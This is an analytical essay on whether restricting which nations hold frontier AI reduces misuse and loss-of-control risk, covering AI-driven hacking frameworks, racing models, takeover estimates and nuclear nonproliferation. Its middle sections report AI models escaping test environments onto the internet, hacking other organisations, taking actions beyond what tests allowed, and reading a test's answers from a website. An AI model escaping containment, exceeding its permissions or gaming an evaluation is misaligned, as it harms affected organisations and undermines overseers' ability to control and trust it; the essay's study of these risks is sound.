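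The framework attackers have used most visibly is ARTEX, which its developer released for free in July. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that it lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. In some cases, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. In one campaign, they took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October after reports of abuse, but others kept distributing copies. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and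 legitimate testers.

ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one. It works with Claude and GPT, but the FBI reports that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, which are capable, cheap and show no visible sign of refusing requests that look like security testing. The NCSC likewise pointed to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets one program send requests to another, and an illegal reseller sells access to a hosted model without the developer's permission, so the buyer may be someone the developer would have turned away.

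Both criminals and states have used ARTEX. According to Microsoft, a group aligned with the Chinese state used it in an operation whose AI agents tried to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. The security company CrowdStrike linked another China-based group to attacks on more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries. The attackers planted malware at nine of the organisations.

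These reports leave the size of the increase unclear. The FBI broadened its warning in December, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), but did not say how many incidents there had been. The US cybersecurity agency CISA says it has responded to "numerous" incidents, but does not distinguish failed attempts from break-ins. Part of the rise may also be due to easier detection, since the frameworks generate a lot of traffic that defenders can notice. None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe.

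These attacks also give little direct support for limiting the number of frontier holders, because the attackers succeeded without frontier systems. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, concludes that models behind the frontier can significantly raise the threat. Lawfare describes an evaluation that found Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, competitive with the leading American models on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. Restricting who may hold the best models would not have prevented anyone from using DeepSeek or Kimi.

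An advocate of restriction can answer that these models exist because Chinese firms had enough chips to train them, and that stricter controls years ago would have left attackers with weaker tools. This is a fair point, and the strongest an advocate can draw from the autumn's evidence. But the harm came from publication, cheap access and poor customer checks. A rule against those would have to cover American firms and resellers too, and keeping frontier systems from a country whose firms publish nothing would not have reduced the harm.

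### What defenders lose

Excluding a nation could also make misuse easier, because its defenders could not use advanced models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. In its forecast of the threat to 2027, the NCSC judged that keeping pace with frontier AI will "almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience for the decade to come". It also expected AI to enable more states and criminal groups to break into networks. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), attackers reportedly used ARTEX to compromise the European Commission in October.

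A country without the best models still benefits when others use them well. If an American company finds a flaw in an operating system and the maker issues a patch, every country can install it. But American companies are unlikely to examine the software that runs Portugal's tax system or a Polish water company's pumps. The engineers responsible for those systems would have to look for flaws themselves, with whatever model they could get.

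How much a frontier model would help attackers is uncertain. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026, and that attacks had not risen comparably by late September. The NCSC observed a marked rise in attacks soon afterwards. David Chismon, a senior technical official at the agency, argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If an AI agent crashes a server, an attacker loses one target, but a hospital may have to cancel operations. According to Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026), the FBI nevertheless wants organisations to automate basic responses, such as revoking stolen credentials, and have staff review them afterwards. Johnson notes that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have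 contributed to outages in the United States.

The autumn attacks are also a poor example of harm that frontier access would have prevented, because a ministry can take basic measures such as installing overdue updates without a frontier model. The NCSC found that the attackers had exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice could have stopped nearly all of what it saw.

The defender's case is stronger for flaws that nobody has found yet. Kimi 2.5 lagged behind the American models at finding these, so defenders with access to frontier models may have some months to look for them before attackers can do so with an open-weight model. An excluded nation would lose that time. Hosted access would be enough to let it use those months without holding a model itself, provided that the supplier did not switch the model off partway through, as Anthropic had to do in June.

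## Loss of control and the number of developers

Stopping malicious users would not prevent accidents, because a developer that means no harm can still build a system it cannot control. For accidents, a developer's engineering matters more than its intentions. Premise 2 holds for accidents only if each additional developer makes it more likely that somebody loses control.

The developer also suffers only part of the harm from its mistake. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if an American system killed everyone, about 96% of the dead would be from other countries. A country that keeps most of the profit and prestige from finishing first, and considers only its own deaths, will accept more risk than the rest of the world would want it to.

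### A race between teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of how competition affects caution. Several teams try to be the first to build a very powerful AI:

1. Each team has some capability, *c*, which the model draws at random from between 0 and a ceiling, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
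3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team scores 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team builds a working AI, it scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The ceiling µ sets how much skill matters. When µ is high, cutting corners rarely makes up for a lack of skill, but when µ is low, a reckless team can easily beat a more skilled one.

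Each team picks the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others choose. The result depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each chooses a safety of µ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or complete safety if µ is at least *en*. A team that lowers its safety slightly improves its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The extra danger hurts it only when it would have won anyway, which happens less often when there are more teams. So adding competitors makes lowering safety more attractive.

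If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose µ and enmity are both 1, and two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, its rival could win by dropping its own safety to just below 0.2. That would give the rival almost a 20% chance of a working AI, which at full enmity it prefers to letting the leader succeed. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, at which point its rival could catch up only by taking no precautions and making disaster certain. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could choose a safety of 0.6 and still win.

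In the remaining version, each team knows only its own capability. The best team still wins, and it takes risks only if its capability is low.

The paper compares two teams with five, at enmities of 1 and 0.5. With µ set at 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
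| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two throughout the table, but not for every value of µ. When teams know everyone's capability, an extra team always raises the risk if there is any enmity. When teams know no one's capability, not even their own, an extra team raises the risk only if enmity multiplied by the new number of teams is greater than µ. Otherwise all the teams choose complete safety. When teams know only their own capability, extra teams raise the risk if µ is low but can reduce it if µ is high, because only weak teams take risks and a larger group is more likely to contain a strong one. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are more dangerous than two until µ reaches about 3.8. If µ is 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

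Even where extra teams raise the risk, the model gives limited support to excluding nations. When all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the best two matters, so removing the fifth-place team does not change the risk. Extra teams are dangerous because each makes it more likely that the top two will be close. In late 2026, the closest competitors of the leading American companies are other American companies, so barring China from AI would not change the gap between them.

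Exclusion might also increase enmity. If a failed attempt at exclusion left all five teams in the race but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk with full information would rise from 67% to 83%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and sharing discoveries. They would also like to reduce the number of teams, but by encouraging groups to merge.

### What the model leaves out

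In the model, the race ends when one developer wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers who trail the leader can also lose control of their systems, so the model may understate the danger of extra developers. It may also overstate that danger by assuming that every precaution slows development, since a test that catches a fault early can save time.

Enmity in the model is also the same between every pair of teams, though OpenAI probably minds losing to Google less than the Pentagon minds losing to China. The model also doesn't include a government that can set a minimum level of safety. If a government could hold every team to a safety of at least 0.9, the risk would be no more than 10% however many teams raced.

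Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that teams know exactly how safe they are. A company that overestimates its precautions may take a large risk while believing it is small.

### Whether a lead buys caution

Advocates of denying AI to rivals can use the model too. With full information, a team whose lead is at least as large as the enmity is completely safe. This formalizes the hope that an American lead over China would leave time for safety tests. But a team in the model can use its lead only for safety, while a real company can use it to launch a product early and a government can use it to build weapons.

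A lead is also of little use if a rival can steal it. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks this is the case today. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he said that if a company built very powerful AI and held it back for safety, there was a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen, and the company could then no longer safely hold back. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he expects this to take months, possibly six to 12, and that he admits his view is not widely held. If he is right, keeping a lead depends first on American companies' own security, which export controls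 cannot provide.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, object to racing to build superintelligence, even for a country that has the lead. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions held by people who want the United States to build it before China. These are that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. But a system that could defeat the armed forces of every great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. Losing control of it would therefore threaten that country's survival, just as a rival's victory would.

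The conditions that would give one state a decisive advantage from AI also make that state more likely to lose control of its system. Such an advantage probably requires a very fast jump in ability, because if AI improved gradually, other states would keep up or would see the threat in time to interfere. Methods that controlled the previous system might fail on one many times stronger, and engineers would have little time to find new ones. A race makes this worse by moving money and staff from research on control to research on capability.

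In the paper's example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it and then either lose control or have the United States at its mercy. If those outcomes are equally bad, the United States should build. But if an agreement or an effective restriction cut China's chance to 5%, the United States should hold back. A government that excludes its rival and builds anyway still runs the 10% risk, but no longer has its best reason for taking it.

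Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, both states get 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

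So the argument depends heavily on how dangerous it would be to win alone. A government that trusts its engineers might put the chance of losing control at 1% and race. The argument also has no force against someone who expects only gradual military gains from AI and wants to deny those gains to China. Katzke and Futerman accept this and distinguish keeping a general lead in technology from racing to superintelligence.

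### Failures at American companies

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) gives the longest account of the OpenAI case. OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and onto the internet. Staff found this and cleaned up, but the models got out again two days later. OpenAI noticed the second breakout only when another AI company, Hugging Face, announced that unknown models had hacked it.

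Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found six in which Claude models had reached outside systems. Robinson (2026), in *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*, warns against treating the disclosures as one failure repeated. OpenAI's models got past a barrier meant to contain them, whereas an outside testing firm, Irregular, had mistakenly left Anthropic's and Meta's models connected to the internet. Irregular told Semafor that its incidents did not involve a "sandbox escape" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately connected its models to the internet, and it recorded 19 actions that went beyond what its tests allowed.

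Some experts thought the companies were making too much of this. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) quotes Andrew Soltan, an Oxford researcher, who said the breakout happened only because testers had deliberately turned the safeguards off. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London said a warning about a model's hacking skills also works as an advertisement for it. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with its own reasons to print criticism of American companies, but Soltan's point is a good one, because customers do not normally get models with their safeguards removed.

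Anthropic at first described its three incidents as an operational failure, not a failure of alignment (the effort to make models behave as people intend). A month later, after the British findings, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also listed two alignment problems: its models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports a similar finding from Redwood Research, a group that OpenAI brought in. Redwood thought OpenAI's models were trying to score well on the test and had no longer-term scheme.

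On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, these were deviations. The companies could stop them once they knew about them, and the known damage was small. But they are still a problem for anyone who wants to restrict AI to the safest holders and assumes that these include the American companies. Those companies are among the richest developers in the world, and they failed to notice what their own systems were doing. The disclosures cannot show that American companies are worse than Chinese ones, because Chinese developers may have had similar accidents that they did not look for or announce.

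### How the leaders have used their lead

The companies did slow down afterwards. Nolan reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. Meanwhile, more than 1,100 employees of the leading American companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary.

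On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Within nine hours, the four biggest American AI companies had endorsed slowing down (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

The clearest case of a company giving up part of its lead came on 30 November, when Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models, and that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied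 by January. Six weeks is 15% to 23% of the American lead over China, as Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra estimated it in July.

These delays count against the claim that competition makes caution impossible. They also suggest that a company doesn't need a secure lead to slow down, because Anthropic had strong American competitors when it announced its six-week delay. But the summer pauses came after the break-ins, and each company decided for itself how long to stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of these ad hoc decisions.

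Amodei still rejects a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Fear of China thus limits how much caution he will accept, and he might accept more if a restriction removed that fear. This is the best reason to think that restricting China would make American AI safer. But he also rejects a stop because he thinks AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely, and neither belief depends on what China does.

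### How likely a takeover is

Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto in November by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if they did not slow down.

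Other people put the danger lower. President Trump gave no number, but he responded to the September call by blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, most put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, and the question was not limited to the next year. AI has improved a great deal in the three years since. Christiano has seen more recent systems, but he is one person judging an event without precedent. A tenfold disagreement between well-informed people would not be surprising.

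The disagreement matters more for how strict a limit should be than for whom it should bind. Christiano's 10% is mostly a risk from the companies closest to superintelligence, which are American. If the United States kept frontier systems from every other nation but let its own companies carry on, most of that risk would remain. Even if his estimate is ten times too high, the remaining 1% still comes mainly from the same companies. Loss of control is therefore at least as strong a reason to limit the leading companies as to limit anyone else, and it supports a rule that binds every developer more than one that treats nations differently.

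### A latecomer that copies

The case for excluding a developer is stronger if it copies a leader's abilities, perhaps by stealing the weights or using distillation, without doing the safety work. Suppose that the leader has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when its AI reaches some dangerous level, and that a careless copier reaches the same level seven months later and has a 30% chance of causing one. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 37%. Excluding the copier would reduce it to 10%, while halving the leader's risk would reduce it only to 33.5%.

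These numbers are invented, and the advantage of exclusion comes from assuming that the copier is three times as dangerous. The only direct evidence from the summer for that assumption concerns Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. During a security test, it went to a website that held the answers and read them. Robinson reports that the head of the firm that ran the test said Kimi lacked guardrails that would have stopped it. But the firm sells model testing, and the test's settings allowed access to the website, so Kimi had not escaped from anything. American models with their safeguards turned off did worse.

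A developer that copies the leader is also behind it. If the leader has kept control of its stronger system, it may be able to use it to find and contain a weaker one that has escaped. This would help less if the weaker system could do irreversible damage before anyone noticed the escape. OpenAI took weeks to notice its own escaped system.

Excluding a latecomer that really is careless would make the world safer for as long as the exclusion worked. But a copier depends on getting access to the leaders' work, so better security at the leading companies would prevent much of the problem. If the copier matched the leader's safety standard, the total in the example would fall from 37% to 19%, which is a reason to make access conditional on that standard and to share the methods for meeting it. The condition would have to cover domestic firms as well, because a start-up in California that trained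 on stolen weights and skipped the safety work would be just as dangerous as one in Shenzhen.

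## What nuclear nonproliferation achieved

Excluding a careless newcomer makes the world safer only if the exclusion works, as premise 3 assumes. Nuclear weapons are the longest test of that premise. Nine states have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Carl Robichaud, who helps run a grant programme on nuclear risk, points out in a 2023 essay for Asterisk that virtually every other invention of the 1940s, including jet engines and electronic computers, has spread around the world. Many more states could have built a bomb and chose not to. Researchers disagree about how much other governments' efforts explain that choice.

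### How the regime works

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Enrichment plants raise the proportion of the rare form of uranium that can explode, usually by spinning uranium gas in cylinders called centrifuges. Reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both kinds of plant also have civilian uses, so a government can build much of what it needs for a bomb while claiming it only wants electricity.

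The main legal barrier is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. Article I forbids them to give nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help any other state make or acquire them. The remaining members promise in Article II not to make or accept nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them. Article III requires those members to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It also forbids every member to export such material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear state unless the material will be under safeguards. Articles IV and VI offer peaceful technology and disarmament talks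 in return. A member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check its accounts against their own measurements. Seals and cameras help them detect tampering between visits. But a state can leave a site off its declaration. In the 1990s the IAEA discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme. It responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. According to Robichaud, 140 states had accepted the protocol by 2023.

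Suppliers added rules of their own after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. They drew up a list of goods they would export only under safeguards, and some formed what is now the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 the group has asked buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including any they built themselves.

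Governments also try to make other states want the bomb less. The United States threatens sanctions, such as an end to aid or trade, against states that start weapons programmes. During the Cold War, both superpowers promised to defend their allies, so the allies had less need for nuclear weapons of their own. An ally that sought its own bomb risked losing this protection.

### Nine states instead of 25

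In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, but Kennedy's forecast drew on a less dramatic secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. It listed eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them (China, India, Israel and South Africa) built nuclear weapons, two of them after 1973. Four other states already had the bomb in 1963, so McNamara's list implied a total of 12, and ten have built one so far. He was further off in expecting many more states to follow soon afterwards as costs fell.

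Since 1960, many states able to build nuclear weapons have chosen not to. Forecasters at the time tended to assume that any state that could build the bomb would do so, and Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, observed that year that no such state had yet resisted. Sweden and Switzerland seriously considered nuclear weapons, while South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil took steps towards them and then stopped. South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil in return for economic and security assistance.

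In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller counts 17 nuclear weapons programmes since 1954, seven of which produced a weapon. The other ten include those of Iran and Syria, which he thought might still be active. He also lists 28 states that operated or began building at least one nuclear power reactor but never pursued a bomb, including Japan, Finland and West Germany, which all had dangerous neighbours.

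### Whether the treaty changed anyone's mind

No state has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. This is weaker evidence for the treaty than it would be if states had joined at random, because a state that doesn't want the bomb loses little by promising not to build one.

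Suppose 20 out of 100 states want nuclear weapons, and half of those 20 will start a programme whether or not they join the treaty. All 80 of the uninterested states join, along with ten of the interested ones. Five of the 90 members (6%) then start a programme, compared with five of the ten non-members (50%). The treaty has no effect in this example, but it seems to reduce the rate by a factor of nine.

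A companion CSIS piece, *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains why researchers cannot easily correct for this. A state that secretly wants the bomb has a strong incentive to behave like one that does not. Historians also disagree about when many programmes started and ended, and there are so few programmes that reclassifying one or two can change a result. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

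Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to solve the problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used yearly data on each country's other characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the NPT, then compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, about one-sixth as high.

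The comparison is fair only if the measured characteristics capture how much each government wanted the bomb, and Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that these measures are imperfect. Their tests suggest that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result, but smaller ones could still exaggerate it. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the treaty helped than that it cut the rate by a factor of six.

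The treaty may also restrain a leader who wants nuclear weapons but inherited membership from a predecessor who didn't want them. Expelling the inspectors would alert other countries to the leader's plans while there was still time to stop them.

### The threat of sanctions

In the 22 cases in Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* where the United States imposed sanctions, they stopped the weapons programme three times. This count can understate how well sanctions work, because it leaves out any countries that the threat of sanctions deterred and includes those more willing to bear them. Fuhrmann, reviewing the book in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), compares it to judging speed limits only by the drivers who get tickets.

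Miller had made this argument earlier, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He combined statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new dataset of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions believable. From then on, states that depended heavily on the United States for trade or protection mostly did not start weapons programmes. The states that did were isolated and had less to lose, so sanctions rarely worked on them.

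South Korea and Taiwan fit this explanation well. Both started their programmes before Congress acted, so they had not expected the penalty. Both depended on the United States and gave up under pressure.

But in the same few years, the Nuclear Suppliers Group was tightening export controls and NPT membership almost doubled, from 46 to 91 countries by 1975. Another reviewer in the roundtable, Julia Macdonald, notes how hard it is to separate American policy from such changes, and Fuhrmann suspects that some of the apparent effect of sanctions belongs to the treaty. The measure of dependence is also a problem because it includes American troops and military aid. Countries that host American troops usually also have an American promise of defence, and might have stayed non-nuclear because of it even if nobody had threatened them with sanctions.

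The threat also requires a credible offer to stop, because a government that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to comply. In a 2019 commentary for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Miller warned that the United States had repeatedly punished adversaries even after they limited their nuclear programmes, citing Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya.

### How much denying supply achieved

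Supplier rules are the closest nuclear equivalent to export controls on AI chips. The case for them is strongest for what the political scientist Matthew Kroenig calls sensitive nuclear assistance. Strategic Studies Quarterly summarises his definition as help designing or building a weapon, a transfer of weapons-grade material, or help building a plant that can produce it. Kroenig found that states that had received such assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than states that had not. France, for example, helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing plant in the late 1950s, and China later helped Pakistan.

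The direction of this result is unsurprising, since a state that receives a bomb design has less to invent, but its size is harder to judge. A review in Pacific Affairs objects that there are very few cases of proliferation, and that Kroenig's narrow definition of assistance leaves even fewer. Governments that seek a reprocessing plant for military reasons are also unusually determined, and some might have succeeded without help.

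Kroenig also tried to explain why states give such help. He argues that states able to project military power abroad lose the most from proliferation, because a nuclear-armed country is harder to intimidate. Weaker suppliers lose less, so they are more willing to sell. The Soviet Union fits this argument poorly, since it assisted China's weapons programme between 1958 and 1960. Kroenig describes that help as grudging and intended to hold together an alliance against the United States.

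Civilian nuclear technology is more controversial. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) argued that peaceful cooperation encourages proliferation because it trains scientists and lowers the cost of a weapons programme. It found that states with more civilian nuclear agreements with other countries were more likely to pursue the bomb. Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), also found that states already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, so the wish for a bomb partly explains the agreements.

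Miller (2017) reached a different conclusion about nuclear power. He took every country in every year from 1954 to 2000 and compared those with power reactors to those without. The last column below is derived from the other two.

| Power reactors in a given year | Country-years | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme | Approximate number of starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
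| At least one operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

Miller found that countries with working reactors were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme. When he also counted reactors under construction, countries with a nuclear energy programme were more than twice as likely to start one. But countries that build reactors are also richer and more industrial. Once he allowed for this, an energy programme raised the odds by only about 40%, which could easily be due to chance, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

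With only 15 starts, the study could have missed a real effect of moderate size. There is even less evidence on whether energy programmes help a state finish a bomb. Four of the nine states that pursued nuclear weapons alongside an energy programme got them, compared with three of the eight that did so without one. If North Korea, where an international consortium briefly started to build power reactors, counts as having had an energy programme, the first success rate rises from 44% to 50% and the second falls from 38% to 29%.

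Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than they seem to. Fuhrmann counted agreements of many kinds, including some for research, and more than 20 of the countries that signed agreements about nuclear power never began building a power station. Miller counted only power reactors, which he thinks create political obstacles to making weapons as well as relevant skills. Foreign intelligence agencies watch these reactors closely, and most depend on imported fuel that suppliers can cut off. At the time of his study, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Selling a technology can therefore give the supplier some control over the buyer, which it would not have if it refused all sales.

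Centrifuges are the hardest case for supply controls. R. Scott Kemp argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build and run its own. Miller reports that a centrifuge plant needs no reactor and gives off almost no detectable signs, and that most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected. If Kemp is right, export rules have been a weak barrier for decades, and most states have stayed non-nuclear because they did not want the bomb enough to try.

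### Other reasons for restraint

Many scholars would expect that conclusion. A memo for a 2016 workshop by the Stanton Foundation lists explanations for why states do or don't seek nuclear weapons, based on security, alliances, available technology, domestic economics and national identity, and finds that the NPT is marginal or irrelevant in most of them.

The evidence is strongest for alliances. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a collection of studies on nuclear proliferation, cite Bleek and Lorber's (2014) finding that security guarantees reduce a state's incentive to build its own nuclear weapons. In the same collection, however, Brown and Kaplow (2014) found that one of the IAEA's main activities, technical cooperation with member states, makes proliferation more likely.

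Explanations based on domestic politics start from leaders' own interests. Etel Solingen, a political scientist, argues that governments whose survival depends on foreign trade and investment avoid nuclear weapons because a weapons programme would drive both away. Governments that rely on self-sufficiency and nationalism have less reason to avoid them. Solingen's explanation is hard to separate from Miller's account of sanctions, and the two may describe the same pressure, because economies that are open to the world are also vulnerable to sanctions.

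Some states had little use for the bomb. New Zealand, for example, has no enemy that a nuclear weapon would deter. Counting all the states without nuclear weapons therefore overstates the nonproliferation regime's success, because many of them never needed restraining. A better count would start with the states that seriously considered the bomb, and among those the regime's record is respectable but much less striking.

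Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a more cynical account, in which the regime worked because the two superpowers colluded. If the United States had let its friends acquire nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have let its own friends do the same. Both sides would have gained little and lost influence over their newly armed allies, so they were better off stopping everyone. Coe restates the argument in the roundtable, citing President Kennedy's worry that an Israeli reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with nuclear weapons. He also notes that an American government committee concluded in the 1960s that the United States could prevent proliferation only with Soviet cooperation.

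Collusion explains well why the United States opposed even friendly nuclear programmes, but it explains less well what has happened since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The regime survived, and its members extended the NPT indefinitely in 1995. Only North Korea has become a nuclear power since the collapse, unless one dates Pakistan's bomb to its first tests in 1998.

The superpowers' cooperation also limits what advocates of denying AI to rivals can learn from the NPT. The treaty restrained third countries with the consent of the two main competitors, and it was not designed to keep the bomb from either of them. The United States had tried to keep its nuclear secrets from the Soviet Union in the 1940s, but the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. Months earlier, American intelligence had judged that they could not have one before 1950 and would most likely have one by mid-1953.

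### Pakistan's network and North Korea

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took home centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts, and Pakistan used both to enrich uranium for its bomb. Khan and his associates later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and also supplied Libya with a weapon design. They bought components from private firms in several countries, had others made in Malaysia and shipped goods through Dubai.

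Khan's network survived for well over a decade because suppliers' rules applied mainly to listed goods and to governments that had agreed to the rules. Pakistan had joined neither the NPT nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and many components looked harmless on their own. In October 2003, American and allied authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

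Khan's career shows how much damage one well-placed employee can do by copying designs. Libya's experience is more encouraging for supply controls. It had money, a willing seller and a bomb design, yet it never had a working enrichment plant. Libya apparently lacked even the modest technical skills Kemp describes, and buying machines did not make up for the lack of engineers who knew how to run them.

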